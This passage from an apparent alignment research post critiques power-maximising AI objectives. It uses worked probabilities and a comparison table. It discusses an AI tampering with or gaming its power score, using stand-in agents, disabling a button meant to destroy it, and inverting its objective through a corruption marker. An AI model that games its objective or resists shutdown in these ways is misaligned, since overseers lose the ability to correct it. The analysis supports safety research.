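An AI installs the connection if it expects failure to take up more than a seventh of the future, and leaves it out if it never expects to fail. Even a small risk can be enough if failures are permanent. With a discount factor of 0.99 per session, the time after a failure gets about 9% of the total weight if the failure rate is 0.1%, and about half if the rate is 1%. Heitzig and Potham ask for a rate above $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, so here above 1%. Their long-term objective also penalises periods of very low power more than a simple average does. With its parameters at 1, it would favour the connection once failure took up about 0.1% of the weighted future.

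The failure assumption doesn't fix a composite score. While the AI works, the composite gets the same 10 or 9 bits whether or not the AI obeys. The AI would have a reason to leave the person with a backup, but no reason to follow the switch in the meantime.

The last row of the table is equivalent to scoring the person without the AI. An obedient AI then gets no credit for the 10 bits it provides every day. Somebody who can speak only through an AI would score close to zero however much the AI helped them, so an AI optimizing this measure could put its effort elsewhere. A moderate failure rate keeps some credit for the help, but designers have to choose the rate, and a realistic one may be too low to change what the AI does.

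Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that starts acting at random or tries to minimise human power. A backup that works only when the AI is silent is useless against an AI that keeps setting the machine at random, so the person would need a way to disconnect the AI. The possibility of such corruption might counteract their robot's tendency to disable the button that destroys it, since a corrupted robot would be worth destroying.

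One proposal represents corruption with a marker in the world model that reverses the sign of the power score when the robot is corrupted. The planner then expects a corrupted robot to make people as powerless as it can. If the working system wrongly concluded that the marker applied to itself, the same calculation would lead it to make people as powerless as it could. Harms's warning about minus signs in front of human values seems to apply here. Designers could avoid this danger by modelling only silent and random failures.

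### Maximising only softly

Heitzig and Potham limit how strongly their robot maximises by having it choose action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power it expects after that action and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it prefers higher scores. At $\beta_r = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta_r$ grows it comes closer to full maximisation.

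Keeping $\beta_r$ low works well when tampering is one option among many. Suppose 1,000 ordinary helpful actions score 1 bit each and one act of tampering scores $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits. The probability that the AI tampers is about 0.25% at $\beta_r = 1$ and about 91% at $\beta_r = 10$.

The gridworld has far fewer options. Under Heitzig and Potham's $P$, two of the five choices score 2.32 bits without helping the person, while opening the door scores 1. If we treat these scores as $Q$, then at $\beta_r = 1$ the AI opens the door 14% of the time and picks one of those two choices 72% of the time. Lowering $\beta_r$ barely helps, because even a completely random AI opens the door only 20% of the time.

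The AI also makes many decisions, so a 0.25% chance of tampering on each one becomes about a 92% chance of tampering at least once over 1,000 independent decisions. Moving a label once may be enough if nobody moves it back. Softness therefore gives people time to notice tampering, but it also makes the AI pass over the most helpful action more often.

Another way to weaken the incentive, which Heitzig and Potham mention, is to use power as a constraint. The AI could pursue a different task, such as helping its current user, as long as long-term human power didn't fall below its present level. It would gain nothing by raising the score above that level. But if the task would reduce people's real power, the AI could still use a stand-in to make up the difference in the score. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the constraint might be impossible to satisfy.

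### Methods and failures compared

In the table, claims marked "published" come from a paper or essay. The other entries are inferences from the definitions and worked examples above.

| Method | Composite agents | Stand-ins | Altered goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation test | Merges a person with an AI that shares their utility (published) | Accepts any that adapt | Can expose an AI that adapts to how opinions change (published), but accepts the new goal |
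| Markov blanket | Allows a boundary on either side of the AI | Accepts anything with a clear boundary | Could exclude direct changes to the brain, but not persuasion |
| Vingean agency | Accepts the composite | Accepts a program that reaches a fixed end unpredictably | Accepts a brainwashed person (published) |
| Plasticity and empowerment above zero | Takes the boundary as given (published) | Accepts any program that reacts and has effects | Measures influence without separating advice from manipulation |
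| Fixed people and channels | Prevents redefinition, but not physical control of the channel | Keeps them off the list unless they fool the detector | No protection |
| Varied actions, fixed AI policy | Separates the person's control from the AI's if the behaviour model covers only the person | No protection | No protection |
| Assumed AI failure | Discourages dependence (published, untested), but doesn't reward obedience while the AI works | No protection | No protection |
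| Soft maximisation | Makes tampering rarer when most other options are harmless | Same | Same |
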